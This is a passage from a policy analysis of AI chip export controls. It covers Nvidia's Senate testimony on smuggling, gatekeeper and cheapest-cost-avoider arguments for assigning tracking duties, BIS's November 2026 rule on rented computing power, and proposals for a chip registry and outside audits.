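At that hearing Jensen Huang dropped his earlier position that there was no evidence of diversion and conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports that he also said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so.

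Huang's statement and the supporters' complaint could both be true, because the profit argument requires only that Nvidia had little reason to check for smuggling, not that it wanted any. If a company has to answer only for what it believed, it has an incentive not to find out more. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" after a closed session two days earlier. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported Mast's complaint that the most frequent answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know".

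An invented example shows how the incentive works. A server maker earns $50,000 on each server and sells 100 a year to a reseller, which quietly sends ten of them to China. If the server maker checks and discovers this, it has to drop the reseller, and so loses $5 million a year. If it doesn't check, it keeps the money and risks a penalty. Leaving aside scruples and the cost of the check itself, checking pays only if

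$$pF > L$$

where $p$ is the chance that the authorities punish the firm for not checking, $F$ is the penalty and $L$ is the profit it would lose by finding out.

Under present law, a firm that doesn't check for diversion has only a small chance $p$ of being penalised, because the authorities have to show that it knew about the diversion or deliberately avoided finding out. If $p$ is 5 per cent and the penalty is $10 million, not checking costs the firm $500,000 on average, a tenth of the $5 million it would lose by finding out. If the law required regular checks, BIS could see that a result was missing without having to prove anything about the firm's state of mind. If that raised $p$ to 60 per cent, not checking would cost $6 million on average, and the firm would do better to check.

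The conclusion depends on requiring both the check and a report when it fails, as the March 2026 wording would. Companies would still have much of their incentive not to check under the 2025 reporting clause alone, or under the June 2026 draft if Commerce left reports voluntary.

The Foundation for American Innovation also supports a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would also raise $p$ by giving people who tip off BIS 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. A sales manager who avoided learning about violations would then have to worry that a colleague who knew about them might report them.

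### Are designers good gatekeepers?

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. For example, an auditor can keep a fraudulent company out of the stock market by refusing to sign false accounts. A chip designer could similarly refuse to supply a suspicious buyer.

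Kraakman set conditions for choosing a gatekeeper, and a University of Chicago dissertation by Huang (a different Huang) reduces them to efficacy, cost and incentive. The gatekeeper must be able to detect or stop the misconduct, must be able to do so more cheaply than the government could, and should already have its own reason to try.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation, are some evidence that a chip designer can do what Kraakman's theory calls for, which is to check on a customer and cut off supply if it meets resistance. Nvidia staff went to inspect a data centre site in Malaysia but could not open certain boxes, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, although Huang says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed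 smuggled chips.

The refusal affected only future shipments, however, and could not recover anything already delivered. Nvidia could act because it knew who the customer was, but a designer's power to withhold chips weakens with each resale. If the suspect is a customer's customer's customer, the designer has to persuade a server maker to refuse the sale, and the server maker has to persuade a distributor.

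Designers can do the job at lower cost than resellers because one company can write a location check once for millions of chips, while hundreds of resellers would each have to build or buy their own system. Having few designers also makes evasion harder. The dissertation points out that when many gatekeepers compete, wrongdoers can shop around for the least careful one. A smuggler whose reseller asks questions can quickly find another reseller, but cannot easily find a source of Nvidia chips that doesn't depend on Nvidia.

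Kraakman's framework favours a gatekeeper that already wants to stop the misconduct, whereas supporters of the Act want to regulate designers because they think designers lack that motive. Their premise about profit explains why designers would need legal pressure and also counts against using them as gatekeepers. Supporters can reasonably reply that penalties would supply the motive, but the government would then have to police the designers as well as the smugglers.

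*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists known flaws of the approach, including that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they monitor and may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing. Nvidia's recent reforms raise the same worry. The company is creating a chief compliance officer post, but the holder will report to Huang as well as to the board. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters that the role was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive".

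Scandal does give chip designers some incentive to act. Nvidia announced its new tracking requirement the day before Huang first appeared before Congress that week. A company that acts only when lawmakers are about to question its chief executive should not be left to police exports without supervision.

### Reporting instead of refusing

The Chip Security Act differs from classic gatekeeper liability because, after a failed check, it mainly requires the designer or exporter to file a report and does not require them to stop selling. Tuch discusses a similar scheme for lawyers, accountants and investment banks, which Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. Gatekeepers would have to report suspicions to a regulator before they were certain. This low threshold makes it harder to avoid the duty by ignoring warning signs.

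Gadinis and Mangels would also give firms immunity if they report and keep acting in good faith. Tuch shows why such immunity is hard to design, and chips would raise the same problem. Suppose the server maker in California reports that the machine in Johor has missed its signal, and the same reseller then orders ten more. If the report protects the server maker from liability for later diversion, it can ship the ten servers without investigating further. If not, the server maker has documented a red flag that could be used against it, and it will be tempted to blame the next missed signal on the network rather than report it.

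A narrow protection would probably work best. Commerce could promise not to use a firm's prompt report as evidence against it over the server already delivered, but still require the firm to resolve the problem before it ships another. Tuch supports the Gadinis and Mangels proposal despite his doubts. He would extend it to encourage gatekeepers on the same deal to share information, because each may lack grounds for suspicion on its own.

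### Burdens on firms that follow the rules

The main opponents are trade associations. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents Nvidia and other chip companies, whose products the Act would cover. In July 2025 it joined TechNet and other industry groups in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Transformer reported that the groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. They objected in particular to notification and reporting duties for export licence holders, and wanted Congress to give enforcement agencies more money first.

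In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, argued that honest American companies would pay for unproven systems and report false alarms while smugglers kept using shell companies. Hoefer called this "regulatory theater" and preferred better customer vetting and tighter oversight of resellers.

Supporters reply that the burden is small. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the reporting requirement "basic" and says companies could choose their own method of verification, possibly including inspections. This is convincing for a designer the size of Nvidia, but less so for a small exporter, which may have to report on machines it no longer controls. Under Hoefer's preferred remedies, as under the present system, a reseller that passes the vetting can still divert the server afterwards.

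The duty might harm customers, a risk neither side says much about. The Chicago dissertation describes how banks responded to money-laundering rules by pulling out of Caribbean countries altogether, which was safer for them than checking each client. A designer with a strict reporting duty might likewise stop supplying small data centres in Malaysia. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems there, has already complained to CRN that Commerce's new licensing rules risk "vilifying an entire region". He said that customers who had passed every screening now faced another layer of compliance.

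### Untested technology

In March 2026 the SIA's president, John Neuffer, said that the association could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (DQIndia, *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*). In the July 2025 letter, the associations had objected in more detail that nobody had validated the technology at global scale or against determined adversaries, and that a demonstration under controlled conditions could not show how it would work across tens of millions of chips and servers. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to run the review. They also argued that many data centres have no reliable network connection. Supporters reply that the bill accepts audits.

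The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the demand for global validation a Catch-22 because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason for delay. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Foster says Nvidia went further in private technical talks, where he recalls its reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

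Supporters are right that a location check can be built, as Fleet Intelligence shows. The associations have a stronger case when they warn about adversaries, because a tool that works on 100,000 processors whose owners chose to install it has not been tested against an owner who wants to defeat it. The risk of cheating is a good reason to test the checks against people paid to cheat them and to combine them with inspections, but not to require nothing in the meantime.

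### Cost and security

The concern that chip security mechanisms would reduce performance is reasonable for a hardware mandate, but it has little force against a software check that runs apart from the main workload, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that the mechanisms would need extra components, power and processing, and argued that even a slight loss of performance could slow the development of advanced AI when multiplied across many chips. But the June 2026 draft does not direct Commerce to require physical changes for location checks.

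The cybersecurity centre raises a more serious objection about security. The same chips run in American government, military and business systems, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive machines are or disable them. The centre compares the plan to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in that access system, and only one commercial phone used the chip.

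The action fund answers that the Clipper chip existed to expose private communications, whereas a location check reads no customer data and cannot switch anything off. The distinction is sound. CSIS adds that the bill's safeguards would, in theory, oblige the commerce secretary to ensure that required mechanisms introduce no exploitable vulnerabilities. The centre's warning about a kill switch is also overstated, because it relies on a clause in the Senate's 2025 bill that only required departments to study ways of modifying smuggled chips.

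Supporters overstate some of their claims. The fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the Act does not. The fund also promises that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they had a problem to report, but the later drafts would let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip. Attackers could probe any program that answers signals from outside, and a central list of chip locations would be worth stealing. Good engineering can reduce these risks but cannot remove them.

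### Foreign customers' trust

The SIA also says that rushed security features could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, has claimed that tracking could make American chip companies "less competitive", a claim the action fund quotes and disputes. Transformer interprets Nvidia's public campaign against "backdoors" as a sign that the company fears overseas customers will stop trusting its chips and buy from someone else.

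The fund argues the opposite. If the United States cannot tell where its chips are, it must either tolerate smuggling or restrict sales to every country where smugglers operate. Those restrictions push buyers towards Chinese suppliers too. Verification would let it sell more to customers who can show that they still have their chips.

Events in November 2026 gave this reply some support. According to Martin, Commerce began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because the risk of diversion there was higher. Rudometkin disliked the delay, but said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking software if it helped customers get approval. He has a commercial interest in that approval because he sells servers. Buyers who cannot get a licence any other way are still better off with a tracked chip than without one, though a foreign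 government may judge the matter differently.

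## The case for putting the duty on the firms that run the hardware

Once the server reaches Johor, the operator is the only firm in the supply chain whose staff can walk up to it without asking. The server maker would need permission to visit, and Nvidia could check on the machine remotely only if the operator installed Nvidia's software and left it running. The case for putting the duty on operators is that the firm with direct access to a chip should answer for where it is and who is using it.

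Operators already keep most of the records needed to track chips, for ordinary business reasons. Technicians need a register that matches each serial number to a rack so they can find broken machines. The billing department records which customer has which chips. At a well-run site, guards log the equipment that leaves the building. These records show where a chip is and who controls it, with some clues about its use. Designers and exporters get them only if the operator hands them over.

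The June draft of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a record of exported chips, and that record would also depend on operators. A network check could keep each chip's location up to date, but the chip's end user may change whenever a rental contract starts or ends, and the operator signs those contracts.

In some data centres, a landlord supplies the space, power and cooling, and a tenant owns and runs the servers. The landlord may notice a lorry taking servers away, but it cannot log into them and may not know who rents time on them. If the duty fell on "the data centre", each firm could say the other was responsible. It would be better to put the duty on the firm that controls the servers, and to ask the landlord only for a record of what leaves the building.

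### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a Yale legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the harm from accidents plus the cost of preventing them. His general test for choosing between possible duty-holders was therefore who could avoid the harm most cheaply. The law should usually place the cost on this "cheapest cost avoider", even if that party did nothing wrong. A railway, for example, may be able to put a gate on a level crossing for less than it would cost every driver to stop and look.

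For chips, the test means comparing this sum for each firm:

$$\text{total cost} = c + (1 - d)H$$

Here $c$ is what the firm spends on checking, $H$ is the harm diversion would do if nobody checked, and $d$ is the share of that harm the firm's checks would prevent.

Suppose a data centre holds 1,000 servers from five server makers. The operator's staff could scan every serial number in two days for about $2,000. If each server maker sent its own team at $30,000 a visit, the same information would cost $150,000. Checks by the operator are therefore much cheaper, as long as both kinds of check catch the same share of diversion.

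The case for operators is weaker against Nvidia's tracking software, because running it on one more server costs almost nothing. The designer may therefore be the cheapest source of location data, provided the operator cooperates, but it has no such advantage in finding out who rents the chips. Under this test, the duty can fall on a different firm for each fact the government wants to know.

Calabresi also wrote that when lawmakers cannot tell who the cheapest avoider is, they can place the cost on the party best able to pay or persuade others to act, which he called the "best briber". An exporter with scarce chips to sell can persuade an operator to do a lot of paperwork, and recent US rules depend heavily on this kind of pressure.

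### When approved operators had to report

BIS has tried making operators report to it directly. In September 2024 it extended its Validated End User programme, which already covered other trusted foreign buyers, to data centres. According to Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024), the new authorization applied wherever covered chips needed a licence, except in countries under a US arms embargo. Once BIS approved an operator, exporters could ship to it without applying for a licence each time. In return, the operator had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

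The voluntary scheme helped enforcement because operators wanted the status, and BIS could punish bad reporting by revoking it, without a trial or an extradition. But smugglers had no reason to join. Operators also reported only every six months, which is a long time in a trade where shell companies disappear after one shipment.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule split the data centre authorization into "universal" and "national" versions, each with its own security conditions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule and removed the data centre authorization, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. This ended the twice-yearly reports from approved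 data centres, which had been the main example of an operator's reporting duty in US export rules.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that abolished the authorization also gave operators a new legal duty. BIS published it on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It deals with rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy covered chips had often been able to rent them in a third country, and BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule's aim as stopping firms from evading the controls this way.

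A firm now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

Total processing performance is BIS's measure of how powerful a chip is. It is roughly the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An earlier White House estimate gives a quick way to convert the threshold into chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the White House equated 26.9 million units with roughly 1,700 advanced chips. That works out at about 15,824 units each, which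 matches the H100, so:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

At eight chips per server, the 95th server puts the total over the threshold. Ninety-five servers at the price of the one in Johor would cost about $24 million, a small order for a large cloud company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Because BIS counts performance rather than chips, fewer chips will be allowed as they get faster.

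The threshold also makes the operator's knowledge essential, because BIS adds together the access of all the restricted companies at a site. If three start-ups with Chinese parents each rent 300 H100s, each is well below the limit of 758, but the data centre exceeds it with 900. Only the operator has all three contracts. The total also covers "linked" data centres, meaning separate sites that share work as if they were one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two of its own connected buildings.

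A customer could still avoid the limit by splitting its rentals among several operators. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators would have 3,500 chips, yet no operator would be over the limit unless the sites were linked. An operator might not know about the other four, and might not notice if the customer linked the sites with its own software. Somebody would have to collect figures from all five to detect this, and the rule does not require operators below the threshold to send any to BIS.

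### A chip can change hands without moving

BIS applied the same limit to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts to provide restricted companies with more than the limit, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The operator of the server in Johor would need a licence before taking on the customer that pushed it over the limit, even if the server never moved.

WilmerHale says the requirement applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. This solves much of the landlord-tenant problem, because that description fits the firm that runs the servers better than it fits the owner of the building.

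Operators that were already selling a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline face future export restrictions, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks operators can reasonably expect it to include anything over 12 million units.

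This is a sharp change from earlier in the year. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told bona fide data centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips.

BIS's legal authority for the new duty is uncertain. It used to advise that a firm selling computing power was not exporting anything, because it shipped no goods, software or technology to the customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control cloud services. Congress has not passed that bill. A court might accept that renting out a chip counts as transferring it, or it might decide that BIS has stretched the term too far. If BIS lost, the operator's duty over rentals would probably need an act of Congress, but the older controls on shipping the hardware would remain.

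### Who has to do what

Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the new data centre control as a control on operators. That fairly describes whom BIS wants to restrain, but exporters do most of the checking and filing.

| Situation | Who must act | What the firm must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered chips are going to a data centre that exceeds, or will exceed, the limit | Exporter | Get a licence | Before shipping |
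| Covered chips are going to a foreign data centre without a licence | Exporter | Get evidence of the operator's customer checks, and warn the recipient that some later changes of use need a licence | As part of the sale |
| Installed chips will be put to a use that exceeds the limit | Operator or owner | Get a licence | Before the change |
| The operator already sold significant computing power to restricted companies | Operator | Get a licence to continue | By 17 February 2027 |
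| A US-headquartered firm receives chips in one of five named countries without a licence | Exporter | Report the transaction to BIS | First business day of the next month |

The customer checks show how the exporter and the operator depend on each other. The exporter must get enough information about the operator's checks to establish, among other things, whether people or companies in the restricted places own or control any of the operator's customers. If the operator cannot or will not provide it, the exporter will be presumed to know that the chips are going to a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review and A&O Shearman describe a refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve. In either case, an operator that refuses to provide the information is unlikely to get its chips.

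The exporter is close to what Calabresi called the "best briber", the party best placed to induce another to act. The operator can easily learn the facts, the exporter has something the operator wants, and BIS can penalise the exporter. The arrangement works well at the time of sale. Afterwards, the exporter's leverage depends on whether the operator wants to buy more, and an exporter that has made its last sale to a data centre may never ask it for information again.

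It also sends sensitive information through a commercial middleman. A server maker might learn that its customer rents to Chinese-owned firms, and then sell servers to that customer's competitors. An operator would have less reason to withhold details if it could report them directly to BIS and give the exporter only a confirmation.

BIS used a similar structure for China itself in January 2026. To sell H200s there, an exporter has to show that the Chinese buyer has adopted compliance procedures that include customer screening. The US government therefore relies on the buyer to find out who is using the chips, and on the exporter to vouch for the buyer.

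### The exception for American companies

The November rule also requires a licence for most covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS made an exception where the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. The exporter must then file monthly reports. A&O Shearman and WilmerHale both say this duty falls on the firm that supplies the chips, rather than on the American operator.

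Suppose the Johor data centre belongs to an American cloud company, and a server maker ships it 20 servers on 10 December 2026. The server maker needs no licence under the five-country rule, but must report to BIS by Monday 4 January 2027. According to National Law Review, the report must give:

- the parties and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any other end users;
- the chips' export classification, product name, stock code and processing performance;
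- the quantity and the date.

The exporter's monthly reports do not include serial numbers. If investigators later found one of the 20 servers in Shenzhen, they could learn from the report that the Johor site had bought 20 machines of that model, but not that this was one of them. The report also covers only the original transaction, so it would still be accurate if the operator sold all 20 servers in February. A yearly statement from the operator with serial numbers would be more useful for tracing stolen machines than twelve monthly reports from the exporter without them.

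The exception does not cover the limit on rented computing power. An American company that rents more than 12 million units to restricted companies from its site in Johor needs a licence like any other operator. This is sensible because American ownership makes it less likely that somebody will carry off the servers but does little to show who is renting them.

One exclusion from the limit does depend on use. An operator may exceed the limit if the restricted companies use the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop, and the firm moving the chips reports the arrangement to BIS. The system may not generate new text, images or software. If the shop's engineers start using the same chips to write product descriptions, the exclusion no longer applies. The exporter has almost no way to discover this. The operator might discover it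 if its contract required the customer to disclose what it runs, but could not do so from usage totals alone.

The November rule is only a partial model for an operator's reporting duty. BIS made operators liable for whom they serve and gave them a reason to check their customers, but it did not ask most of them to report regularly which chips they have.

### When the operator is the smuggler

The most serious objection to relying on operators is that an operator diverting chips will not report itself. This matters even if most operators are honest, because a few dishonest ones can account for most of the diversion. Suppose 190 of 200 operators (95 per cent) are honest, but the other ten are responsible for eight of every ten servers that illegally leave a data centre. Even if every honest operator reported perfectly, their reports would reveal only two of every ten diverted servers, so $d$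 in Calabresi's sum would be 0.2.

A false report is easier for investigators to prove than smuggling. To prove smuggling, they may have to follow a server through several countries and show who knew what, whereas to prove an inventory false, they need only show that a listed machine was not in the building when the operator signed. An operator that files an inventory with serial numbers also has to keep it consistent with its power bills, repair requests and customer invoices.

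This duty would also help BIS detect chips that a shell company diverts before they reach any data centre. If the law required the named data centre to confirm receipt within 30 days and list the serial numbers, a missing confirmation would alert BIS even if the reseller said nothing. A real data centre whose name a smuggler had used would have good reason to deny ordering the chips.

Neither reply works if the operator lies and nobody visits the site. A shell company can pose as a data centre as easily as a distributor, and can confirm deliveries to itself. Before the first shipment, BIS would have to establish that the site exists, and afterwards someone other than the operator would have to inspect it. The written attestations that the June draft would accept have the same weakness.

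### Operators beyond American reach

Foreign operators are also harder to punish than American designers, because US officials need the host government's help to investigate them. The United States can still punish some foreign companies. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million for sending sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required licences. The goods, worth about $72 million, came from outside the United States, but US export rules still covered them. BIS acknowledged that Bosch disclosed the violations itself and cooperated with the investigation. Bosch also has a lot to lose in America, so the case is much weaker evidence that BIS could collect a fine from, for example, a two-year-old company with a rented office in Kuala Lumpur.

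The usual reply is to threaten the chip supply of firms like that. The November rule lets BIS notify companies that specified items need a licence because of an unacceptable risk, so BIS could single out a suspect data centre without waiting for a conviction. It can also put a foreign firm on the Entity List, its export blacklist. In May 2025 BIS warned that it could list foreign companies that train AI models for Chinese firms if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A chip designer can also cut off a firm on its own, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed.

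Whether the threat works depends on how much the operator wants to stay in business. On Epoch's price estimates, an operator that sold 100 of its servers to smugglers would gain between $12.5 million and $25 million. If the operator ran a one-in-four risk of detection, in line with Epoch's central assumption, and getting caught cost it nothing except future supply, honesty would pay only if

$$0.25 \times V > \$25 \text{ million}$$

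at the top price, where $V$ is the value to the operator of being able to buy more chips. $V$ would therefore have to exceed $100 million. An established cloud company that plans to expand for ten years may well clear that bar. For a shell company, $V$ is close to zero, and the threat is worthless.

Licence conditions could narrow the gap. BIS could let a new operator have ten servers first and release the next batch only after the operator had accounted for those. The operator could gain at most $2.5 million by diverting the first batch, so the prospect of future supply would need to be worth only $10 million to keep it honest. Honest newcomers would have to build up slowly while established competitors bought whole clusters, but that would still be better for them than a refusal. The five-country licensing rule is an obvious place to set such conditions, because most non-American operators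 in those countries now need BIS's approval for every shipment.

An operator could also turn to Chinese chips, so it would lose less if American supply stopped. BIS has tried to make that riskier by warning, in May 2025 guidance, that using advanced Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, "risks violating" US export rules. The warning may deter a bank or a multinational more than a small cloud firm whose customers are mostly Chinese.

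The host country is often better placed to act. On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, would need a permit and have to give at least 30 days' notice. If the Johor operator shipped its server to Shenzhen without a permit, Malaysian officials could prosecute it under Malaysian law without needing to extradite anyone. But the permit covers only hardware that leaves the country, so neither the Malaysian government nor BIS would learn from it who is renting the machines that stay.

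### Customers with hidden owners

Even an honest operator within easy reach of American law may not know who controls its customer. Suppose the start-up in the Johor example is a Malaysian company that is 60 per cent owned by a Singaporean holding company, which is in turn 60 per cent owned by a Chinese firm. The Chinese firm's financial share in the start-up is only 36 per cent, but it can outvote the other owners at both levels. An operator that looked only for majority financial stakes would miss the Chinese firm.

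Holland & Knight thinks the November rule covers this kind of case, because BIS's note on customer checks includes indirect control as well as ownership. The duty also extends beyond the customer's shareholders. If an independent Malaysian start-up uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the chips count as serving that company. The operator could not find this link by searching company registers, because it is in a contract between its customer and another party.

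Nobody further up the supply chain is likely to be better than the operator at finding out who the customer is. The operator negotiates with the customer, sees which bank account pays the bills and can ask who will use the results. It can require the customer to sign a declaration stating who owns it and which companies it is working for, and reserve the right to end the service if the declaration is false. A designer or server maker would have to get the same information second-hand. This advantage is enough for Calabresi's test, which favours the party that can do the job at the lowest cost, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

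A reasonable rule would penalise operators that skip a required check or ignore a clear warning, and protect those that check properly but are still deceived. If BIS penalised every operator that a customer had deceived, cautious firms would refuse any start-up with an Asian investor, much as banks abandoned whole countries under anti-money-laundering rules. But if any signed form were enough to protect the operator, smugglers would lie on the form.

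Operators should also check customers more thoroughly when they rent more computing power. Checking the ultimate owner of every customer that rents one chip for an afternoon would cost more than many of those rentals earn, but a few days of questions add little to a contract for several hundred chips over several months. If the operator still cannot find out who is behind the company, it can refuse the contract before the customer uses any chips.

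## The case for dividing the duty and having outsiders check it

The Johor operator knows who rents its chips, but not how many servers the reseller bought or where the rest went. The reseller knows both of those things but little about the tenants. Because no firm in the chain has all the information, some researchers would divide the tracking and reporting among the firms and have outsiders check it.

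The most detailed proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Avellar and Grunewald review ten ways to verify where chips are and who uses them, and for most they consider whether BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor should do the work. They recommend combining several methods because smugglers can evade any one of them. They do not fully list who should report what, but their proposals fit a rule that the firm that first learns a fact should report it and someone with no stake in the result should check it.

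### Who learns what first

Applied to the server bound for Johor, the rule would divide the duty like this:

| Fact | Who learns it first | Who reports it | Who can contradict a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chips exist, by serial number | Chip designer | Chip designer | Fabricator, from its production counts |
| Which chips are in the server | Server maker | Server maker | Anyone who later opens the server or queries its chips |
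| The server has left for Singapore | Server maker, as exporter | Server maker | Carrier and customs |
| The server has a new owner | The seller, at each sale | That seller | The buyer in the same sale |
| The server has reached Johor | Operator | Operator | Carrier; auditor |
| The server is still there | Operator | Operator | Auditor; whoever runs a network check; the operator's own staff |
| A start-up is renting the chips | Operator | Operator | Auditor, from contracts and bills |
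| The start-up is working for another company | Start-up | Start-up, to the operator, which passes it on | The start-up's staff or its client |
| A network check has failed | The firm that runs the check | That firm | Operator, by showing the server to an auditor |

In the table, the operator has the most to report, but everyone else's reports depend on facts from the designer and server maker. Without their serial numbers, BIS could not tell whether the machine in a rack in Johor is the one that left California.

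The row on the start-up's own client is the weakest, because the only people who could expose a lie work for one of the two companies in the contract. The row on resale has a similar problem. A second confirmation is useful only if the second firm might tell the truth when the first one lies. If one reseller in five and one operator in ten would independently confirm a false delivery, both would confirm one false delivery in 50. If the same person owned both companies, the operator's confirmation would add nothing. A smuggler therefore has good reason to own both companies, and only someone outside the chain can catch him.

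### A central registry

The reports would need to go to one place. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of chip serial numbers and their owners, which the June draft of the Chip Security Act would allow but not require. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly recommend tracking chips under a future treaty from a point where they are easy to count, such as the factory. They think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few firms make the chips.

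The server maker would open an entry for the Johor server by listing its eight chips and naming the Singapore distributor as the buyer. The distributor would confirm receipt and later name the reseller. The reseller would also confirm receipt and then name the operator, which would confirm the serial numbers once the server was in its rack. BIS would therefore have reports of each sale from both the seller and the buyer.

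If the reseller sent the server to Shenzhen but claimed to have delivered it to Johor, the operator's confirmation would be missing. If a shell company confirmed the delivery using serial numbers copied from a real data centre, the registry would show the same machine at two sites. Epoch compared Chinese and Malaysian trade figures in a similar way. A registry would let BIS make that comparison for a single server within weeks.

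Avellar and Grunewald would also have BIS build an online platform where exporters would upload reports on their customers. Software would compare these reports with export licences, which show who may buy, and shipping records, which show what moved. It would flag reports filed for the wrong building and customers that had bought enough chips to need a report but did not have one. BIS staff would then review the riskiest cases. This would help catch exporters that hid a customer above the reporting threshold, because the shipping records would still show how much that customer had bought.

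Matching could also close a gap in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which lets a Chinese company stay below the limit by splitting its rentals among several operators. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers report each customer's total use twice a year and share information with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. BIS could then add up the use reported under each customer's name. A customer that rented through five shell companies would still avoid detection unless the operators had traced them all to the same owner.

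The registry's main weakness is that much of the chain is outside the United States. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that tracking re-exports would take cooperation that BIS may not get everywhere. BIS does have some leverage in Malaysia, because most covered chips going there now need a licence, and it could make registration a condition of that licence.

A simpler version could come first. In June 2025 researchers asked BIS to require companies to notify it of advanced AI chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). BIS could start a registry without waiting for a new platform if it added serial numbers to the monthly reports that some exporters must file under the November rule and extended those reports to licensed shipments.

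### What BIS can do with its own staff

BIS could not check many of these reports itself. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a summary of a 2026 working paper with Onni Aarne, says that BIS has one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 checks a year on users of all controlled products. Grunewald and Aarne estimate that inspectors would need to make about 70 visits a month for every million AI chips to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a given chip's diversion within six months. At that rate, two million chips abroad would require about 1,680 visits a year, more than BIS now makes for all controlled products.

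According to Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026), a Commerce Department audit found that regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China end up. Their workload is also growing. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warned in February 2026 that more licensed trade would take more resources to monitor, and nine months later BIS introduced new licence requirements for covered chips going to Malaysia and five other countries.

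The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would not close the gap, and they also blame outdated technology. More money would help, but BIS would still have to hire and train inspectors and get them into buildings in countries where it has no police powers.

### Accredited auditors

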